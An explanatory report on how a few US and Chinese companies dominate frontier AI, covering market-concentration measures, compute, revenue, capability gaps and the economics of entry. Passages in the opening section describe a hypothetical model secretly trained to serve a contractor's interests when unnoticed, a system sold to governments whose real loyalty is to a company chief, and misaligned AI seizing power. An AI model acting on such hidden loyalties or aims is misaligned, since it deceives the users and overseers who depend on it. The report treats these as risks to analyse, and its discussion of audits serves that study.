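# Control of Advanced AI by a Few Companies in the United States and China: Causes, Dangers and Remedies

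## What does it mean for a few companies to control advanced AI?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. Economists and competition lawyers study these companies as they would any industry with few sellers. Researchers on AI risk have a further worry: AI may become so much more able than people that whoever runs it would hold more power than any company or government has held before. Some people inside the industry share it. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In August 2026 he said he feared that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling the technology, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...*

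A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

### How companies make and sell a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how software turns an input, such as a question, into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these numbers. They first collect and clean text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. In post-training, people or automatic checks score the model's answers, and further adjustments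 make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training takes less computing but much more human labor, and developers use it to shape much of the model's behavior, including what it refuses to do and whose instructions it puts first. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, and sells access to it. Some customers subscribe to an app. Others have their own software send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), usually for a fee that depends on use. Either way, the weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the customer receives only the output. If a model is open-weight, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model or alter it.

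AI models depend on several other industries. Chip designers, above all Nvidia, supply the processors, and specialized factories make them. The chips go into data centers, and cloud companies rent out the computing capacity, or compute, which analysts often count in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. Model developers and others use the models to build applications, from coding assistants to customer-service bots.

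Some of the lower layers are more concentrated than the models. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 percent by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, three of the hyperscalers (companies that own very large fleets of data centers), control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

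A company can work in several layers at once, as Google does by designing chips, owning data centers, training models and selling applications. Working across layers can strengthen one company's position while weakening another's. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that Google's chips brought competition to a market that Nvidia had nearly to itself. One can therefore infer little about competition at one layer from the number of companies at another.

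### Measuring concentration

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's choices affect prices and the other sellers' choices. Market power is a seller's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the level competition would allow. The two often go together and are easy to confuse, but they are different. Goldstein and Salib use "market power" loosely, for a market that one firm or a small handful controls entirely. Yet they also count only about three companies at the very front of AI and call the industry fiercely competitive, which makes sense only if a market can have few sellers without those sellers having much power over prices.

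The usual yardstick for concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) sets out the method: square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. If *n* firms have equal shares, each holds 100/*n* percent and the index comes to

*n* × (100/*n*)² = 10,000/*n*.

Three equal firms therefore score about 3,333 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The department treats a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so a market of five equal firms (2,000) is highly concentrated and one of six (1,667) is moderately concentrated. Squaring makes large firms count for more. Three firms with shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent score 6,600, nearly double the score of three equal firms.

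The department uses these thresholds to screen mergers. A company does not break the law just by selling in a market that scores 3,333. The department presumes harm only when a merger adds more than 100 points to a market's score and either the score is above the threshold or the merged firm would have more than 30 percent of the market.

The result also depends heavily on how the market is defined. Suppose three companies serve the United States and its partners, three others serve China and its partners, and all six are the same size. If customers on each side cannot buy from the other, there are two markets, each scoring 3,333. If they can, the same six companies form one market that scores 1,667, below the threshold for high concentration. Market shares are also hard to measure in this industry because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its maker, and that use does not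 appear in sales figures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* lets officials count the significant competitors instead in such cases.

### Sales, possession and direction

An index of sales also omits any model that its developer has never put on sale, which is a serious gap for advanced AI. When people say a company "controls AI", they may mean that it makes a large share of the sales, that it alone has the strongest systems, or that it can direct what those systems do, wherever they run and whoever is paying.

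The company that sells the most AI, the company with the most capable model, and the company that controls how that model behaves may all be different. Suppose Alder sells most of the world's AI subscriptions, but its app runs on a model it rents through an API, which any rival can rent on the same terms. Birch has trained a model far more capable than anything on the market, but uses it only in-house and sells nothing. Cedar does post-training for Birch as a contractor, and its engineers have secretly trained the model to favor Cedar's interests whenever it can do so unnoticed. An official who measured revenue would find Alder but miss Birch, which has the strongest system, and Cedar, which decides what that system does if the secret training works.

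The example is made up, but each part has some basis. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a nonprofit that advises people on careers, notes that companies already use some models without releasing them. It calls Cedar's trick a "secret loyalty" and says it may become possible as AI improves. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers both possibilities for a company with a large lead. It could keep its best AI for itself, or sell the government a system whose first loyalty is to the company's chief executive. The sale would look like an ordinary contract, but the company would still direct the system the government was using.

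A developer that publishes the weights of its model, making it an open-weight model, may see it spread across the world and still have little say over what people do with it, because users can retrain the model and run it on their own machines. The developer keeps some influence because its original training still shapes how unaltered copies behave, but it can't revise those copies or switch them off.

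Direction matters more for AI than for most products because one set of weights can run as a great many copies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the course of AI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, then "basically 10 minds" get to decide almost everything. His figure rests on the large assumption that people will have handed over most decisions by then, but the arithmetic is sound. A hundred thousand copies of one model share whatever dispositions its training produced, unlike a company's hundred thousand employees, each of whom might object to an order.

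### Three companies in each bloc

In the scenario examined here, superintelligence arrives while about three companies lead in each of two blocs, one around the United States and one around China, and each company has close ties to its government. A bloc is a group of countries that share technology and security ties.

Writers on AI and world politics often describe two contests, one inside the other. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, who directs the technology policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the world of AI bipolar and names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as its largest private innovators. Segal reports that many leaders of the top developers expect present methods to keep working, which could bring superintelligence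 within three to five years, and that other researchers doubt it.

The number three has a less solid origin than its frequent use suggests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he expected "three, maybe four" players, as in cloud computing. For China, the number goes back at least to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who bet that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would come to dominate the Chinese market, while the United States might have four leaders: xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Bloomberg, *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout*, 2025). Goldstein and Salib count "three, maybe three and a half" at the present frontier, which is close to both forecasts.

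Amodei runs one of the companies he expects to survive, so his forecast is convenient for him. Lee's is less convenient, since he left out his own company, 01.AI. But both men were predicting how many firms the commercial market would support. Their forecasts don't imply that those firms will be equally advanced when superintelligence arrives, or that each will do what its government wants. Three companies could have equal sales even if one had an unreleased system far ahead of the others.

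The companies' ties to government also differ greatly between the blocs, from obedience to open conflict. According to Segal, the Chinese Communist Party commands China's technology companies, while the United States has not yet settled whether companies or the state should govern AI. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even as American forces were using the company's model in operations in Iran.

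### Extreme power concentration and lock-in

Concentrated power is a larger fear than high prices, which are a familiar harm that governments have tools to deal with. Stead and Hobbs, following the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favors, even when others resist. Their definition of extreme power concentration has three parts. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. Second, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the resulting order becomes so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

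80,000 Hours uses a stricter definition, a world in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Even seizing a powerful government would be only a step toward that, because no single institution today makes all such decisions. According to the guide, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. A company could therefore grow many times over, and become richer than any in history, without coming close to meeting either definition.

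Other writers call entrenchment "lock-in", though they disagree about its scope. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions, quotes a broad one from Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023), under which any property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. That would cover good arrangements as well as bad ones. The physicist Jess Riedel ties the term to a world with a single highest decision-maker whose values never change, which would exclude a world of two rival blocs. A definition between these is more useful for discussing corporate control, with lock-in meaning a distribution of power so entrenched that later generations cannot realistically change it. Two blocs could reach that point together if the rulers of each were secure at home and neither could dislodge the other.

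Until now, the rulers of even long-lasting regimes have eventually died, and they have needed their subjects' work. Strikes have little force where machines do that work. 80,000 Hours adds that AI systems might keep applying a dead ruler's values indefinitely, and Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a hypothetical constitution whose AI interpreters would hold to its founders' exact views for as long as the system ran.

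Much writing about the dangers of AI concerns misalignment, in which an AI system fails to pursue the aims its makers intend. A misaligned superintelligence might take power for its own ends. But power could become extremely concentrated even if AI is aligned, because alignment does not determine whose aims the system serves. Cotra therefore calls the position of a far-ahead company precarious "even if misalignment is not an issue". Successful alignment could even increase the danger, because people who want power have less reason to hold back once they can trust the AI not to turn on them. 80,000 Hours lists their fear of misaligned AI as one reason power might stay dispersed.

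Efforts to reduce one danger can worsen the other. In August, Altman complained that people afraid of losing control of AI would give up too much liberty for safety and so help put AI in a few hands. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since he was arguing against the stricter regulation that his rival Amodei favors. But 80,000 Hours, which has no product to sell, concedes part of the point. It says a sole developer would have no competitors pressing it to skimp on safety, so concentrating development could make an AI takeover less likely while leaving the developer's owners with nobody to check them. Some measures would reduce both dangers. An outside audit for hidden aims in a model could catch either a loyalty that Cedar's engineers planted or an aim that nobody intended.

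## How many companies are at the front in each bloc?

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, release the most capable AI models in the world. The number at the front depends on the measure, since two companies take most of the revenue and at least four have similar amounts of computing power. In China, no measure consistently puts the same three companies in front.

### The American leaders

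In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, published in late November, Gul (2026) called the American frontier "largely a contest among just three companies". Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (called xAI until SpaceX bought it) also train models. Gul gives no test scores for this ranking.

Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the industry, does publish scores. Comparing models is awkward because few have taken all the same tests, and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI therefore fits one statistical model to all the results at once. It gives each AI model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, so that

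expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises as ability increases. The resulting scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index.

By May 2026 OpenAI's best released model scored 159 on it, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Meta was about a month behind Anthropic, but the margin of error on Meta's score runs from 151 to 164, so it is unclear which of the two was ahead.

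The spring scores also cover only models the companies had released. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees had a version of a stronger model, Mythos Preview, from February 24, and estimates its score at 161. Anthropic launched a comparable model, Fable 5, only in June, so it was probably further ahead of Meta than the spring scores indicate. Google's position has been less secure. In July scaling01 found that its models trailed the best Chinese ones on a different measure, the Artificial Analysis index, though Gul still placed Google among the leaders four months later.

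### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap averaged eight points on the index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace. The two estimates can differ because the frontier advances in jumps, so a follower may match what the leaders had four months ago just after the leaders have moved well beyond it.

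The choice of test matters even more. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put K3 a month and a half behind the American frontier. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, which suit K3. On Epoch AI's index the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. In advanced mathematics K3 trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI, found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in computer security.

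These lags all measure how long ago the leaders had what the follower has now. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will need to reach what the leaders have now. scaling01 projects that Moonshot and another Chinese start-up, Z.ai, would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after its launch. This lag is longer because Mythos Preview was a large advance, which the backward-looking figure for K3 leaves out. The forward-looking figure is less certain, but it matters more for predicting who would reach superintelligence first.

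Public tests tend to understate how far trailing companies are behind. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others. On a public set of competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 got 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 got 100. On a private CAISI test, in which a model must rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 got 42 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78. Z.ai had placed its model's coding between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In the spring, CAISI had put V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, about eight months behind the frontier.

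Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, and I would not lean on those figures.

Stanford's AI Index put the gap between US and Chinese AI model performance at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures as 9 percent for May and a "record-low" 6 percent for June. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3 percent, again the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The April and May figures differ so much because the analysts were measuring different things. A percentage gap also shrinks anyway as scores approach 100.

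The newest estimates of the lag in months show no such narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October in computer security. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). Six or seven months is a fair central estimate for released models.

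### China's changing leaders

Kai-Fu Lee's three Chinese favorites in 2025 were DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, but two companies he left out, Moonshot and Z.ai, have since had leading models. By April 2026 Moonshot had the top Chinese score on Epoch AI's index, 152, though Alibaba and Z.ai were well within the margin of error at 150. CAISI thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed it on the main indexes a month later, and by October Z.ai had the top open-weight model in computer security.

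About four Chinese companies lead the country's field in general ability: Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Gul counts dozens with competitive models, but that list mixes companies near the frontier with companies whose models are popular or good at one thing. Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June after training it without Nvidia chips. Within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many companies' models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has one of the strongest video generators.

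### Who uses the computing power, and who owns it

For the United States, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also estimates how much compute five developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
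| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

There is no large gap between third and fourth place. Meta used about 84 percent as much as Anthropic, and their ranges mostly overlap. If these five companies were the whole market, its HHI would be about 2,220, the same as a market with about 4.5 firms of equal size.

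The estimate for OpenAI has a better source than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted that figure into a number of chips. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or the memo may be wrong.

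OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Google and Meta own vast amounts of hardware but give only part of it to their frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. That is three times what Google DeepMind used. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including Anthropic. Meta uses much of its capacity to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

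Ownership of AI compute is therefore concentrated in a different set of companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Meta held about 10 percent, so the other four held around 61 percent. Stead and Hobbs attribute two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which looks too high.

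It is sometimes unclear which company compute should be attributed to. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for its own customers, OpenAI cannot switch those chips to research, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI counts similar capacity as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it. These choices can change an estimate by 10 to 25 percent.

Rented capacity can also change hands quickly. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). That was about half the compute SpaceXAI had used at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was already well ahead of SpaceXAI.

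The five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent. In a deliberately naive case from Epoch AI, those two start at 20 percent, grow a third faster each year than the world total, and reach about 80 percent within five years. The latest spending figures also suggest that their share is rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The table's entry for Anthropic is probably the most out of date.

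Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, somewhat less than Anthropic alone was using. Epoch AI's total excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate of more than 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, far too few to close the gap, but has no estimate for the rented capacity. It also does not divide the Chinese total by company, so these data cannot be used to identify the three Chinese companies with the most compute.

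### Revenue

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. Annualized revenue is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The market for generative AI was then approaching $200 billion, so the two companies had more than half of it. In a $200 billion market, they alone would contribute about 1,460 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), and a third company with 19 percent would take the total past 1,800, the threshold for high concentration.

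Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is partly due to accounting. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its share. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that the two companies take 89 percent of revenue among 34 leading AI start-ups, a sample that excludes Google and Meta because they are not start-ups. Because Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business, the sales figures can establish two leaders but not a third.

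Epoch AI reported in October that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A Chinese firm can build capable models and still earn little. Z.ai, for example, took in $105 million in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of company finances, omits Alibaba for lack of data, so its list of large Chinese sellers is incomplete.

### Why a count of models makes the field look open

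An August 2026 paper in *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) appears to contradict all this. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, used data from July to calculate an HHI for each layer of the AI supply chain. He reports a score near 490 for developers of frontier models in 2025, equivalent to about 20 equally sized firms, and concludes that models are the least concentrated layer.

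The score is low because he defines a developer's share as its share of the models released that year. The sample has 164 "frontier" models for 2025. A minor model counts as much as the best one in the world, and four versions of one model count as four models. Suppose three companies each release one model far better than everyone else's, and 40 others release one ordinary model each. This method gives an HHI of 10,000/43, or about 230, even though only three companies are at the frontier.

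When Akimitsu groups the models by their developers' nationality, the score for 2026 is 5,539. He calls this figure provisional, and it rests on 23 models, released through July. That score is possible only if three countries produced 16, 6 and 1 of them. If one of the 16 had come from the country with 6, the score would have been about 5,200. For 2025 he counts 79 Chinese models and 68 American ones, which implies a score of a little over 4,000, and that is the fairer comparison with 490. Stanford's AI Index lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese, so even the order of the two countries depends on the count used.

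Akimitsu measures usage by shares on OpenRouter on July 20, 2026. The largest provider had 19 percent, no other reached 16, and the HHI was 1,149. Chinese models drew about 66 percent of the activity and American ones 33. These figures are poor evidence about the market as a whole because they leave out most of it. People who use ChatGPT, Gemini or ByteDance's Doubao do not go through OpenRouter, and neither do large companies that buy directly from a developer, as *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, from the investment firm Wing VC, acknowledges. OpenAI alone has around a billion users. OpenRouter's customers are software developers who can switch models easily, so low prices matter a lot to them. The sample is good evidence that cheap Chinese models compete hard for their business.

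Akimitsu's wider finding holds up better. He scores high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI chip) at 4,174, advanced chip packaging at 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, at 10,000. These scores don't depend on OpenRouter or on a count of models.

### Where "three" fits

The United States has about three leading companies by ability in late 2026, close to Amodei's forecast of "three, maybe four". By compute, it had four or five at the end of 2025, but since then SpaceXAI has rented capacity to its rivals and Anthropic's spending has soared. Two companies lead by revenue, with Google an unknown distance behind. Meta is the most likely fourth company at the front, because it has enough compute to keep competing and its spring score was hard to distinguish from Anthropic's.

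A group of three leading Chinese companies is still only a forecast. At least four developers are close in general ability, their order changes within months, and newcomers still join them. The data on compute and revenue are too thin to rank them. All of them are about half a year behind the American leaders and share a small fraction of the computing power. For three Chinese companies to reach the front, the field would have to shrink, through failures and mergers or because Beijing chose favorites, and the survivors would have to catch up with the Americans.

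## Why do so few companies compete at the front?

The usual explanation is that training a leading model costs a great deal, and a company has to spend the money before it sells anything and then earn it back from customers. Writers on the industry disagree about how many companies can do that at once and whether the number is falling.

### The natural-monopoly argument

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Economists call the cost function of such a market subadditive. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then

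C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

In the simplest case, a firm has a fixed cost *F*, which it pays however much it sells, and a constant marginal cost *c*. Two such firms producing Q₁ and Q₂ units spend 2*F* + *c*(Q₁ + Q₂) in total. One firm producing the same total spends *F* + *c*(Q₁ + Q₂), which is *F* less. Building a second railroad beside the first wastes money in the same way.

The economists Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that AI has this cost structure. Pre-training is a large fixed cost, adapting a model to a field such as medicine is a smaller one, and answering a question costs little. A single model can also serve many industries, so its developer doesn't have to start again in each. The law professor Tejas Narechania made a similar case in 2022, writing that "machine-learning-based applications seem computationally subadditive" (quoted in Goldstein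 and Salib). He and another legal scholar, Ganesh Sitaraman, have since called for the government to act before the industry consolidates.

Narechania conceded that the fixed costs of software seemed trivial compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating them would waste little. That comparison is much less convincing now that Anthropic has spent nearly $10 billion on compute in a single quarter, the third of 2026, though part of that went to serving customers.

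User data could add to the advantage of size. A popular product collects more data, which its developer uses to improve the model and attract more users. Economists call it a network effect when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Korinek and Vipra expect this effect to be much weaker in AI than in social media, because a ChatGPT user gains nothing directly when somebody else joins. They worry more about habit, which makes users slow to switch. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT and Microsoft's products built on OpenAI's models took 69 percent of spending on generative AI. But habit did not protect OpenAI's lead for long, and by July 2026 Anthropic was reporting more revenue than OpenAI.

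### Amodei's forecast of three or four companies

Dario Amodei expects AI to end up with three or four players, like cloud computing, because high entry costs tend to produce a small group of firms. Monopolies like Facebook's usually come from network effects, he said in his February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A newcomer with $100 billion would still have to acquire the skills that the existing companies have built up, and its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. He said that firms in such an industry earn some profit, but their margins are not astronomical.

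Patel objected that three leading companies already existed and none was making a profit. Amodei replied with an example that used made-up round numbers. In it, a model cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so over its life it makes $2 billion. But the company is also spending $10 billion this year to train the next model, so it loses $7 billion overall. Amodei expects those losses to end when training budgets level off. The budgets must level off eventually, because compute cannot keep tripling every year in an economy that grows by 10 to 20 percent a year, which is his own optimistic guess.

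A company can't just stop training, though. Patel pointed out that it would enjoy its margins for about two months and then no longer have the best model. To stay at the front, a company therefore has to keep paying for training, unlike the owner of a railroad, who pays to build it once.

### Cournot's model

Amodei said the industry would settle into a Cournot equilibrium. In the Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price adjusts until everything sells. The model suits firms that commit to capacity in advance, as AI developers do when they sign contracts for data centers.

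Suppose the price is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total that all firms produce, and each unit costs 20 to make. A firm producing *q* earns (80 − *Q*)*q* before fixed costs. If it makes one more unit, it gains about 80 − *Q* on that unit, but the price falls by 1 on the *q* units it was already selling. It should therefore expand until 80 − *Q* = *q*. With *n* identical firms, *Q* = *nq*, which gives

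*q* = 80/(*n* + 1), and earnings before fixed costs of 6,400/(*n* + 1)² for each firm.

| Firms | Output of each | Price | Earnings of each before fixed costs | After a fixed cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 711 | 411 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 100 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 256 | −44 |

With a fixed cost of 300, the market supports exactly three firms. If a fourth entered, each of the four would lose 44. With three firms, the price is twice the marginal cost, but each firm keeps only an eighth of its revenue as profit, which fits Amodei's description of the margins.

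This market is a natural monopoly by the cost definition, since one firm could make the same 60 units for 600 less. It still has three firms because a newcomer enters if it expects to cover its own costs. Buyers would be worse off with a single firm, which would make 40 units and charge 60 for each. The buyers' gains (what they would have been willing to pay, minus what they do pay) and the firms' profits add up to 2,100 either way, but buyers get 1,800 of that with three firms and 800 with one.

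Amodei gave another set of round numbers that fit the same model. A company spends $50 billion a year on compute to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, so it has $100 billion left before training costs. It spends another $50 billion on training. If three companies are in that position, a fourth would reduce the amount left to $64 billion each, which still covers training. A fifth would reduce it to $44 billion, which does not. The market could therefore support four companies, or three if rivalry pushed each one's training costs up to $70 billion. The numbers are only illustrative, so they don't confirm his forecast, but the number of companies clearly depends on how much the leaders choose to spend.

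The number of firms a market can support also depends on how they compete. If firms with identical products compete on price instead, each undercuts the others until the price reaches 20. No firm then recovers its fixed cost, so the market can support only one. Korinek and Vipra thought in November 2024 that the industry was close to this kind of competition, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models. By February 2026, however, Amodei described margins over running costs as very positive. Differences between products help explain how companies can avoid a price war. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a customer who likes Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics may keep paying for both.

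The model includes only what a firm earns from selling AI. But Meta can also use its AI models to sell advertising, and a government may want a national champion whatever it costs. Either motive might keep a fourth company in the market at a loss of 44, and the other three would then lose money too until one of the four left.

### Rising costs and growing demand

If the fixed cost in the example rises from 300 to 500, only two firms can stay. Above 711, only one can. Higher demand makes room for more firms. If the number of buyers doubles, so do each firm's earnings before fixed costs, and a market with a fixed cost of 300 has room for five firms. If the fixed cost and the number of buyers both double, the number of firms stays the same, because it depends on the ratio between the two.

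Now suppose that the fixed cost triples every year while the number of buyers only doubles. The market supports three firms at the start, two after one year and one after three. Korinek and Vipra describe a similar situation in AI, where spending on compute to train leading models had been growing about threefold a year. They concluded that the number of firms a market of a given size could support was "shrinking fast". But the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether it or the spending would grow faster.

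So far demand seems to have grown faster than costs. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the generative AI market in 2023, and by July 2026 the market was approaching $200 billion. The two estimates may not cover quite the same products, but they imply growth of at least fourfold a year. On the simple model, more companies should now be competing at the front.

Growth in the AI market has not brought more companies to the front, probably because the leading companies choose their own fixed costs. A bigger market makes a better model worth more, so they spend more on training, and anyone who wants to compete has to do the same. Economists call this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost. Growth can therefore fund more spending by the same few companies without making room for others. When Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than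 buying $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion.

Amodei thinks diminishing returns limit this escalation. A model's ability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a company that devotes 70 percent of its compute to training instead of 50 gets 1.4 times as much training but only a slightly better model. It might do better to spend the money on serving customers or on engineers. Diminishing returns give a company a reason not to put everything into training, but they don't stop total spending from growing as fast as revenue allows.

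China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. By the same arithmetic, four firms could survive in a market a tenth the size of the one in the example only if each had a fixed cost of no more than 25.6, less than a tenth of the 300 that supports three firms in the larger market. Yet at least four Chinese developers are close to one another in ability, so either they reach that level very cheaply or somebody is covering their losses.

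### Fast followers and user data

Goldstein and Salib reject the natural-monopoly argument mainly because fast followers, developers that match the leaders' results some months later, spend much less than the leaders did. Open-weight developers, they write, consistently offer models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier, often for free. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the cost of the research behind V3, but Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now repeat the work without paying for that research again.

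They compare AI to a railroad industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, roughly as fast as the cost of training a model of a given ability has been falling. Any monopoly in such an industry would be brief. But the DeepSeek example spans about 21 months, and the saving over six months is much smaller. If costs halve every eight months, a follower six months behind still pays 2^(−6/8), or 59 percent, of what the leader paid, which is a large sum when the leader has spent billions.

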